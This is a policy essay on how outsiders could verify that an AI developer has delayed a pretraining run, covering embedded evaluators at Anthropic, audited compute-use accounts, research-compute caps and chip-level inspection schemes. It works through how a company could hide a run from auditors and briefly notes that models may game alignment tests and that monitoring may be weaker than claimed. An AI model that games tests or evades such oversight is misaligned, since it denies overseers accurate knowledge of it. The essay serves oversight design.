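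A model's knowledge cutoff is weak evidence of when its pretraining began. If Anthropic's next model had no information about events after October 2026, the company could have started pretraining in November, as first planned, or in January with data it had collected earlier. Information about events in late January would show that some training took place after them, but midtraining or later stages could have added it to a model whose pretraining began months before.

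The release date can be more revealing if the developer also discloses how much compute it used. Suppose a company promises not to start pretraining before 11 January and releases the model on 1 March, 49 days later. The illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips could perform at most

49 × 3.456 × 10^24 ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP

in that time. If the company reported 4 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, it would have needed about 236,000 such chips, and more once post-training and safety tests had taken their share of the 49 days. If satellite estimates put its sites at 150,000 chips, even an error of a factor of 1.4 would bring the total to only 210,000. The company would have to explain whether it had used chips elsewhere, run them more efficiently than expected or started early.

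This calculation depends on documentation that developers often withhold, as OpenAI did with the size of GPT-4. The EU's AI Act requires providers to record a model's training time and compute and to give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request, but not to publish it. An official could therefore make the comparison with much better figures than a journalist could. Neither could make it for a model used only inside the company, because there would be no release date.

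By the time outsiders can examine a released model, the training run is over and the company has gained whatever it hoped to gain by starting early. Rivals can still refuse to trust its next promise, and investors or regulators may be able to use a discrepancy with its public statements to demand the training logs. A developer that expects to publish its compute and release date must also consider whether those figures will contradict a false statement before making one.

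## Outside evaluators working inside the company

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. He called this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. Evaluators working inside Anthropic could look up what its chips have been doing and ask the people who run them, which nobody can do from outside the data centre.

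Amodei made this commitment without waiting for rivals, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. He also wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe, not halting training, with outside evaluators confirming that the company has taken that time. This suggests he mainly wanted the evaluators to judge whether Anthropic was being careful enough, rather than to establish whether a training run had started.

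### The published terms

Anthropic followed with details on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun giving access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Talks with others, including Hugging Face, were at an early stage.

METR's team has six people. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, as Сизов reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with alignment colleagues.

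METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. The company can still demand redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. But Anthropic decides what falls into these categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

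Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the assessment of Anthropic it published in November, but it accepted free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it. Three days before Amodei's essay, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. In his November essay, Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, which could make the arrangement mandatory. Anthropic also aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

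OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published similar terms. Both companies, along with Meta and Amazon, have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments. METR has also tested the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The companies that signed the White House Accord pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company can satisfy that pledge by having an auditor visit for a few weeks.

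### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the fullest example so far of what deep access can produce. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

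METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends heavily on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. It settled on about twice the earlier rate for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

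Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it could redact anything that wasn't already public. That right was much broader than the one in its October terms, perhaps because the work began two months before the company announced those terms. METR could freely share its main conclusions and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

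Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in late November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A legislature that wants to see the evidence therefore still needs Anthropic's permission, even when outside evaluators work inside the company.

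### Comparing public and private accounts

METR has also reviewed several of the Risk Reports in which Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the company that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in the February report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence, but it was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

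The review of 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more limited and drew only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers had started before the company announced employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions and only minor changes. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They were less confident in the company's safeguards and alignment training.

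Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have revealed a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have believed.

The November assessment came with another comparison of public and private versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

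In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public wording was defensible but sounded more certain than the company was. A training commitment can mislead in the same way, for example if a company says it has not begun pretraining but leaves out a very large "test run". An evaluator who sees the internal plans can point out such an omission, though the correction to Anthropic's statement came about three months later.

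Preparing evidence for an outsider can also lead a company to correct its own mistakes. Before disclosing its three incidents of unauthorised access in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts. It reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that, while gathering material for METR in August, it found a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A company's list of its computing clusters could also be incomplete by accident.

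### Checking that a pretraining run has not begun

To confirm that Anthropic is keeping its six-week delay, evaluators would need more than access to models and transcripts. The table lists the main things they would need and how close METR is known to have come to getting each one.

| What evaluators would need | What they could learn from it | What METR is known to have had |
|---|---|---|
| Records from the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs | Which large jobs ran, when, and on how many chips | Data on training compute, but no scheduler access that either side has announced |
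| A full list of clusters, including rented chips, with the invoices | Whether the scheduler records leave anything out | Nothing announced |
| Compute budgets and earlier training plans | Whether the company really meant to start in November, and which chips it has reserved for January | Nothing announced beyond the data on compute and staff numbers |
| Freedom to question any employee | What a job was for, and whether its name was misleading | About 15 interviews, and encouragement to staff to share information |

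No public mandate so far specifically includes this work. Amodei's September wording is broad enough to cover a delay, since it has evaluators check that Anthropic keeps its commitments. But the October terms give METR the tools to assess risk, and a team doing that would ordinarily rarely need a list of rented chips. Anthropic also gave "compute or training information" as an example of what it can't share publicly, so METR and the company would need to agree on how much METR could disclose about its checks.

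METR's team was at Anthropic for months before the delayed run was due to start. If the team saw the training plans in October, it could say whether Anthropic had scheduled a run for November. This would answer the suspicion that the company presented an ordinary gap between runs as a sacrifice. An evaluator who arrived in December would have to rely on old documents and people's memories.

A small team could probably manage the work. On the illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips, at most 20 jobs can use 5,000 chips or more at the same time, few enough for six people to investigate each one. A smaller job could perform at most about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP in six weeks, far less than a leading company's next model is likely to need. The company could split one run into several smaller jobs, so evaluators would also need to talk to staff and see what weights each job started from.

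Redaction would matter less here than it did for the assessment of research speed. METR could state what share of Anthropic's chips it had checked, and that it had found no pretraining run above a given size up to a given date. Rivals would learn little from this that Amodei hasn't already announced. The public would still have to trust METR, but only on a factual question.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" too soon. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could prove false, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to game such tests.

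Her criticism applies strongly to whether Anthropic will be safe enough to start training in January, but much less to whether it has already started. The second question requires a definition of "started" and good records, but no theory of alignment. Answering it could therefore be a good early job for embedded evaluators, although a correct answer would not show that the company had used the extra time well.

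### Independence and the power to insist

The newsletter writer Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only as much authority as Anthropic allows it. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. As Gyges pointed out, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest, which a rule against owning shares does not address.

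METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is the best evidence against the charge that it is too close to the company. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once and questioned how the company described its own speed. But Anthropic broadly agreed with the November findings, and in most of the reviews METR ultimately agreed that the risk was low. METR has not yet had to announce that Anthropic broke a promise, which would be a much harder test of its independence. After a review in 2025, METR also acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game them.

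The objection about staff is harder to answer for broad questions than for narrow ones. The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks) and still left a range from 1.3 to 3. Six people working on nothing else would have 36 person-weeks during a six-week delay. That may be enough to check for a large run, but probably not if they also have to investigate incidents and review Risk Reports.

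Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks. In the United States, those examiners work for public agencies and have a legal right to see a bank's records and question its officers under oath, and the bank can't make them leave. METR's staff have no such rights. They can only ask for information, and Anthropic can end their access. METR is more useful to outsiders in one respect, because it publishes its findings, while bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential. Supervisors can also take money from the companies they supervise if the law sets the fees, which is how national banks pay for much of their federal supervision.

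Until a law gives evaluators similar powers, they could make it harder for a company to withdraw its consent quietly by publishing statements on a fixed schedule. Suppose METR promised to report every two weeks on whether it had found a new pretraining run and whether it still had the access it needed. Anthropic could still cut off that access, but the public would know within two weeks, because METR would either report the loss or miss its deadline.

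An evaluator working inside both OpenAI and Anthropic could also tell each company whether the other had stopped training, without showing either one the other's records. This would provide some of the verification that both companies say they need before slowing down together. For now, only Anthropic is known to have offered the necessary access. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as a training run. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, EconoTimes reported. For example, two statements that "no run has begun" would be little use if one evaluator counted test runs and the other did not.

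## Audited accounts of how a company uses its chips

Embedded evaluators could confirm much more quickly that a training run hadn't begun if the company already kept complete records of how it used its chips. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that frontier developers keep such records, publish regular summaries and let outside auditors check them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) recommended these disclosures as the first step towards pacing. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explained how a company could produce them.

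### From a log of jobs to a published summary

The company first sets up a database that accounts for all the chip-hours it uses. Each entry records the type of chip, the time, the number of chip-hours and who started the job. For a research job, the entry also includes the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job launched. When the company runs a finished model, the entry instead records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is later used for training. It also includes a transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids the company from keeping one.

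To add up the hours, the company converts its different chips to one unit, such as the equivalent of an NVIDIA H100. For example, 60,000 older chips and 20,000 newer ones that are each twice as powerful would count as 100,000 older chips. If the company rated each newer chip at only 1.5 older ones, its accounts would omit computing power equal to 10,000 older chips, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the conversion ratios.

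AI tools and human reviewers then sort the jobs into categories. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) give example shares for a company before and after it moves chips away from capabilities research.

| Category | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Running models for customers through apps and other software | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work used for training | Output for customers that the company later trains on, directly or in paraphrase | 2% | 1% |
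| Safeguard classifiers | Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | Training more capable models, experiments to improve algorithms and data, and other research that advances capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | Research that does very little to advance capabilities, such as some safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | Spare chips, chips out of service and new ones not yet in use | 7% | 7% |

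The company divides its internal inference between the two research categories by purpose. Internal inference includes running coding agents and evaluations, and generating a model's attempts at tasks during RL.

About every two weeks, the company would publish the share of its compute going to each use, its methods, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or another channel where misreporting carries real liability. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully to protect themselves.

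The change in the example would cut capabilities R&D from 64,000 chips to 19,000 on the illustrative cluster of 100,000. Serving customers would gain 32,000 chips, and the classifiers and non-capabilities research would gain 7,000 each. The company could earn money from most of the chips it moved if it found enough customers.

But a cap on the share doesn't stop the amount from growing. Anthropic's spending on compute is roughly quadrupling each year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a company's fleet grew that fast, after about ten and a half months 19% of it would equal 64% of the original fleet.

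### Wrong records and missing chips

Lifland says an auditor must establish that the chips it can see were used as recorded, and that the company isn't using any unrecorded chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future.

A promise not to start a training run needs both checks, because a company could break it on rented chips that the auditor doesn't know about, or in a declared data centre by mislabelling the run. Lifland argues that nearly every other limit on AI research also needs both, unless the limit requires companies to switch off their chips.

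AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal, warned that a developer could have another company generate synthetic data or run RL attempts and send back the results. It suggested that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on work done for customers. The auditor would then need to examine purchases of data as well as computing.

### A month with a hidden training run

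In this invented example, a company has promised not to begin pretraining but secretly uses about 12,000 of its 100,000 chips for pretraining over a 30-day month. It records the run as serving customers. The figures are in millions of chip-hours.

| Category | Company's records | Actual use | Evidence to compare with the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 21.6 | 13.0 | Tokens served and customers' bills |
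| Safeguard classifiers | 3.6 | 3.6 | Volume of customer traffic |
| Capabilities R&D | 36.0 | 36.0 | Code, data and the weights each job started from |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 5.8 | 5.8 | A random sample of projects |
| Idle | 5.0 | 5.0 | Power use |
| Secret pretraining | 0 | 8.6 | None, because the records have no such entry |
| **Total** | **72.0** | **72.0** | **Invoices and lists of chips** |

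The total is correct, so counting chips would not expose the run. But the company served its customers 65 trillion tokens that month, and the auditor found in tests that one chip-hour can serve about 5 million. Serving customers should have taken 13 million chip-hours, 8.6 million fewer than the company recorded. The auditor can also check the safeguard classifiers, which would have been busier if customer traffic had been that high.

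An honest company might have some of this gap too, because it keeps chips ready for busy periods. If the auditor knew only that each chip-hour served between 4 and 5 million tokens, customer work might account for up to 16.3 million chip-hours. The company could then hide about 3.3 million chip-hours in that category, enough for roughly 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Hiding a run among non-capabilities projects would be risky because of the random sample. If a fraction f of that category's compute were really a secret run, 30 independent draws would include it with probability

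1 − (1 − f)³⁰.

That is about 96% when f is 10%, but only 45% when f is 2%. The auditor would also have to examine the code, because the company could falsely describe the run as something harmless.

If the company instead recorded the run as capabilities R&D, the published share would be accurate even though the company had broken its promise. The summary doesn't separate pretraining from experiments or RL, so it can't show whether Anthropic has begun its delayed run. The proposed entry for a research job doesn't name a model, so an auditor would have to work out from the code and data whether the job was pretraining new weights. The auditor could help verify a promise like Anthropic's by also reporting the largest new pretraining job it found.

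A company could split the run into many smaller jobs. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist concluded that this is probably detectable, based on what they thought cloud providers could realistically observe. If the company had rented another 12,000 chips and left them out of its records, every category in the table would look right. The auditor would discover the run only by finding that suppliers had charged the company for 80.6 million chip-hours, not 72 million.

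### What a 6% error leaves room for

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method could verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They also warn that figures can be wrong even when nobody lies outright, particularly when a company classifies its own research or uses outside computing. Employees might also hide work from their leadership.

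If the 6% refers to all the company's chip-hours, the company could hide about 4.3 million chip-hours a month in the illustrative cluster, half as many as the example run used. The chip-hours hidden during a six-week delay would provide about 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly four times the compute used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model. These amounts would grow in proportion to the size of the company's fleet.

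You put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 6% of that would be almost $600 million. Griffin's account of GPT-5 put the cost of a single training run at $500 million.

An error of this size matters much less for a cap on research. If a company reported using 15% of its compute for capabilities R&D, the true figure might be 21%, which is still far below 64%. The disclosures would therefore be better at showing that a company had substantially slowed its research than at ruling out one secret run. To rule that out, the auditor would also have to investigate individual jobs.

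More precise checks may have to wait for better technology. David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verifying a treaty were not yet ready to deploy. In the meantime, an auditor would depend mainly on records, invoices and interviews.

### Which research counts

Dean and Larsen classify work as capabilities R&D if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. They admit that the category is hard to define crisply, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't put work that greatly advances capabilities in the other internal categories.

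*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. Cutting the work the definition covers should slow AI progress substantially, companies shouldn't be able to escape it by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three, but would leave the company no room to do safety research or serve customers. Westover and Sheffield therefore allow exceptions, but would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress.

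Under a tight cap, this caution might lead a company to avoid safety research that also made its models more useful, because it would have to give up other capabilities work to do it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that accounting rules should avoid discouraging responsible work of this kind. Giving safeguard classifiers a separate category solves the problem for monitoring but not for alignment research.

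The AI Futures Project had earlier doubted that a regulator could separate safety research from capabilities research, since most projects would mix the two and the company would know far more about them than the regulator. It suggested making companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that secretly did capabilities research under that label would then pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. But researchers might avoid using the company's best methods in their safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant. The group proposed starting with about 5% of compute and raising the share to perhaps 25% if the arrangement worked.

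The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a narrower approach in which companies would move resources away only from automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks, and only after that research crosses a set threshold. This would affect less of their ordinary work, but an auditor would have to judge each activity's risk as well as its purpose.

### The software overhang

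Lifland argues that a company that delays its training runs but continues its research builds up a software overhang of unused methods, which could cause a sudden burst of progress when the runs go ahead. In the meantime, China could steal the methods, or they could spread to other developers. He therefore wants to slow the research as well as the runs. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also prefers a cap on internal research compute to a six-month pause in training runs.

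A rough calculation supports the argument. If a company starts no large run for a year while its number of chips quadruples, and normal research cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third, its next run will have four times the chips and methods three times as efficient, or 12 times the effective compute. If the company also cuts capabilities R&D from 64% of its compute to 15%, and its methods improve proportionately more slowly, those methods will become only 3^(15/64), or about 1.3, times as efficient.

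| Compute needed after a year of normal research | Effective compute of the next run if research continues | If research is capped at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 12 times as much | 5 times as much |
| One ninth | 36 times as much | 7 times as much |

The cap makes a bigger difference when methods improve quickly, which is when a sudden jump would be most worrying. The true jump would probably be smaller than the table suggests, because some methods that work in small experiments fail in a large run. OpenAI, for example, discovered the weakness in Orion's data only during a large run. A company without new models may also have less revenue, investment, talent and data for research. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists all of these as ways that progress can lead to further progress. But the company could use the chips it had reserved for training to run more experiments. All these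 effects are much smaller over Anthropic's six weeks than over a year.

Capping research doesn't remove the fourfold increase in chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to another AI Futures Project plan, under which the United States and China would pause software progress while building up massive amounts of compute. If the deal broke down, the extra chips would speed up the intelligence explosion it was meant to prevent. The same could happen under a 15% cap, because a company that abandoned it could move chips from serving customers back to research and quickly have over four times as much research compute.

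### Whether a 15% cap would buy a year

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The estimate assumes that companies start on time and keep to the cap, and that less compute substantially slows their research.

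Researchers disagree about how heavily research depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need compute. Under this assumption, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. The paper calls the assumption contestable and notes that it rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

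A simple model suggests that a year is possible but near the upper end. Assume that the company's fleet quadruples every year, that it would otherwise spend 64% of its compute on capabilities R&D, and that research advances in proportion to that compute. If an explosion would have come T years after the cap began, it now comes after t years, where

4^t = 1 + (64/15) × (4^T − 1).

If the explosion would have come after one year, t is about 1.9, a delay of 11 months. If it would have come after six months, the delay is about 8 months. The delay can't exceed about 12.6 months, which is how long the fleet takes to grow enough to cancel out the cap. If research advances only with the square root of compute, the 11-month delay falls to about 7 months. The delay would be longer if the fleet grew more slowly.

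In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 innovations used to pretrain two well-known models and doubted that compute caps alone would slow such innovation very much. But he found that the compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubled each year, so a cap might matter more in future. Under a cap, companies would also keep their most productive work. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that some uses of compute, such as training a model to reason, improve it much more than others.

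Even if the estimate is right, Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up a more durable policy. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares caps with rules that make companies wait before using new models for research, like the one Amodei has proposed. Lifland and Dean judged caps about as good or slightly better, and thought a combination would be best because a cap works immediately and a wait has more effect later. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, prefers restricting the internal use of new models.

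### Secrecy, cost and rivals

Publishing fortnightly figures could help competitors. A sudden shift of chips from research to serving customers might reveal that a company was about to release a model, and a fall in idle chips might show that a new data centre had opened. Lifland says public disclosure is desirable but not essential, so an auditor could see the details and publish only whether the company had kept its promise. The auditor would still have access to the company's code and data, and a leak of either could be very damaging.

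Some customers have contracts that prevent the company from keeping their prompts and the model's answers, so the auditor couldn't read transcripts of that work. It would have to rely on token counts, bills and perhaps confirmation from the customers, which makes this traffic a weak point in the accounts.

Keeping the records probably costs a leading developer little. Anthropic is spending on compute at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, so even a $40 million logging and auditing system would add only 0.1% to that spending. A developer would lose much more by giving up research, especially if rivals used the time to overtake it.

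The proposal doesn't force rivals to take part. A company that discloses its figures can show that it has slowed down, but it learns nothing about competitors that don't disclose theirs. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer good methods to steal. But Chinese developers could still do their own research, and an American company that slowed down could still fall behind an American rival that didn't.

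### What companies have disclosed so far

No company appears to have agreed to the AI Futures Project's scheme, though Anthropic has come closest. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to follow, and said embedded evaluators would monitor such figures. The company expected its own figures to change if developers coordinated a slowdown.

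Anthropic estimated that between 13 and 20 July, safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute and research carried out by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The 6% is close to the share in Larsen and Dean's example before the slowdown, in which non-capabilities work takes 4 of the 68 percentage points spent on research. But the figures cover a single week, and Anthropic chose the definitions and made the estimates itself.

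The company's stock-market filing covers a longer period, and a false figure in it could bring legal penalties. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. The split is in dollars and doesn't separate pretraining from other research, so it couldn't confirm the January delay. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic had not filed its contracts to buy computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft by early November. An auditor would need those contracts to check whether any chips were missing from the company's records.

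## Checking the chips themselves

An auditor who relies on a company's records needs a way to tell whether the company has falsified them. Since 2023, researchers have been designing checks for verifiers who don't trust the developer at all, such as one government checking another. These checks use evidence from the chips, or from the cables and power lines connected to them. Most exist only as designs or small trials, and no frontier developer has announced using one to verify a training commitment.

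### Shavit's design

Shavit's 2023 scheme consists of snapshots taken by the chips, a training record that explains the snapshots, and a directory of who owns which chips.

During training, each chip holds a piece of the model's weights in its memory. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would copy that piece at random times, about once every ten days on average. The developer would store the copy, and the chip would keep a hash of it, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew when the next copy was due could load harmless weights just beforehand.

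A verifier can learn little from a piece of a model alone, so the developer must also supply a transcript of the training that produced it. The transcript contains the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and full copies of the model saved during training. The verifier picks pairs of consecutive copies, repeats the training between them, and checks that the result is close to the second copy. If the training in the transcript produces the weights in the snapshot, the verifier knows which run the chip was working on.

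To protect the developer's secrets, the verifier initially receives only hashes of the transcript. The repeated training runs on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier learns whether the transcript passed and whether the run followed the rules, but doesn't see the data or the weights.

To build the directory, governments would track each chip from the factory to its owner. Shavit thought this was practical because fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Inspectors would then choose chips at random from the directory and either visit them or have them sent to a neutral site. They would check each serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.

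### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a secret run uses a fraction f of the developer's chips. A chip chosen at random has a probability of 1 − f of not being part of the run. If inspectors make n independent choices, the probability that they all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one chip from the run is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the run uses 10% of the chips, 22 inspections give a 90% chance of finding it and 44 give a 99% chance. This holds whether the developer has ten thousand chips or a million, because the chance depends on the fraction of chips the run uses, not the total.

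On the illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP over six weeks would use about 69% of the chips, and three inspections would have a 97% chance of finding it. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 7%, so it would take 33 inspections to have a 90% chance of finding it.

The formula assumes that every chip in the run already holds a snapshot. If a chip takes 0.1 snapshots a day on average, the probability that it has taken at least one after t days is 1 − e^(−0.1t). Multiplying f by this probability shows how soon inspectors could catch the 10^26 FLOP run.

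| Days since the run began | Share of its chips with a snapshot | Inspections needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 34 |
| 3 | 26% | 12 |
| 7 | 50% | 6 |
| 30 | 95% | 3 |

Inspectors could therefore catch a large run within days, provided that they could read the snapshots immediately and the transcript check was reliable. A promise not to start a run is also easier to check this way than a limit on its size, because any snapshot of the new model is evidence of a breach. With a size limit, a snapshot from early in a run does not show a breach, since the developer might have stopped before reaching the limit. This is why Shavit's guarantee covered only runs that reached twice the limit.

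Inspectors also need a complete directory of chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, uses 10,000 for a secret run, and leaves 5,000 of those out of the directory. Only about 5.3% of the listed chips are part of the run, so 22 inspections have a 70% chance of finding it, rather than 90%. If all 10,000 are missing from the directory, inspectors could examine every listed chip and find nothing. Shavit acknowledged that many older chips lacked the necessary security features. He also expected some chips to need exemptions, because firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

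The least certain assumption is that the developer has not falsified the transcript. Researchers have found ways to fool earlier versions of the retraining check, and Shavit left a secure version as an open problem. A developer could, for example, report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit proposed requiring every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate. Under a promise like Anthropic's, which allows further training of existing models, the developer would also have to show that the weights in a snapshot descended from one of those models.

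Shavit estimated that checking ten million chips worldwide for training runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. Epoch AI now counts about twice as many frontier chips, so the same job would need at least twice the staff.

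### Six layers of evidence

In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed a wider search for evidence, using six largely independent layers of verification. The system was meant to work even if a state was determined to cheat.

| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | The most detailed record of what each chip ran | The verifier may not trust the manufacturer, and insecure chips may need replacing |
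| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | A separate estimate of how much computing took place | Checking what the work was probably also requires a trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff, with no new technology | Loyal accomplices may stay silent |
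| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's permission | Other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues thought that each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself. Combining layers helps most if they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each missed half of all violations, together they would miss only one in eight. But a tap, a sensor and a chip's security features would all miss a run in a data centre that the verifier didn't know about. Staff and intelligence agencies might discover it, so the less technical layers are worth keeping even after the hardware improves.

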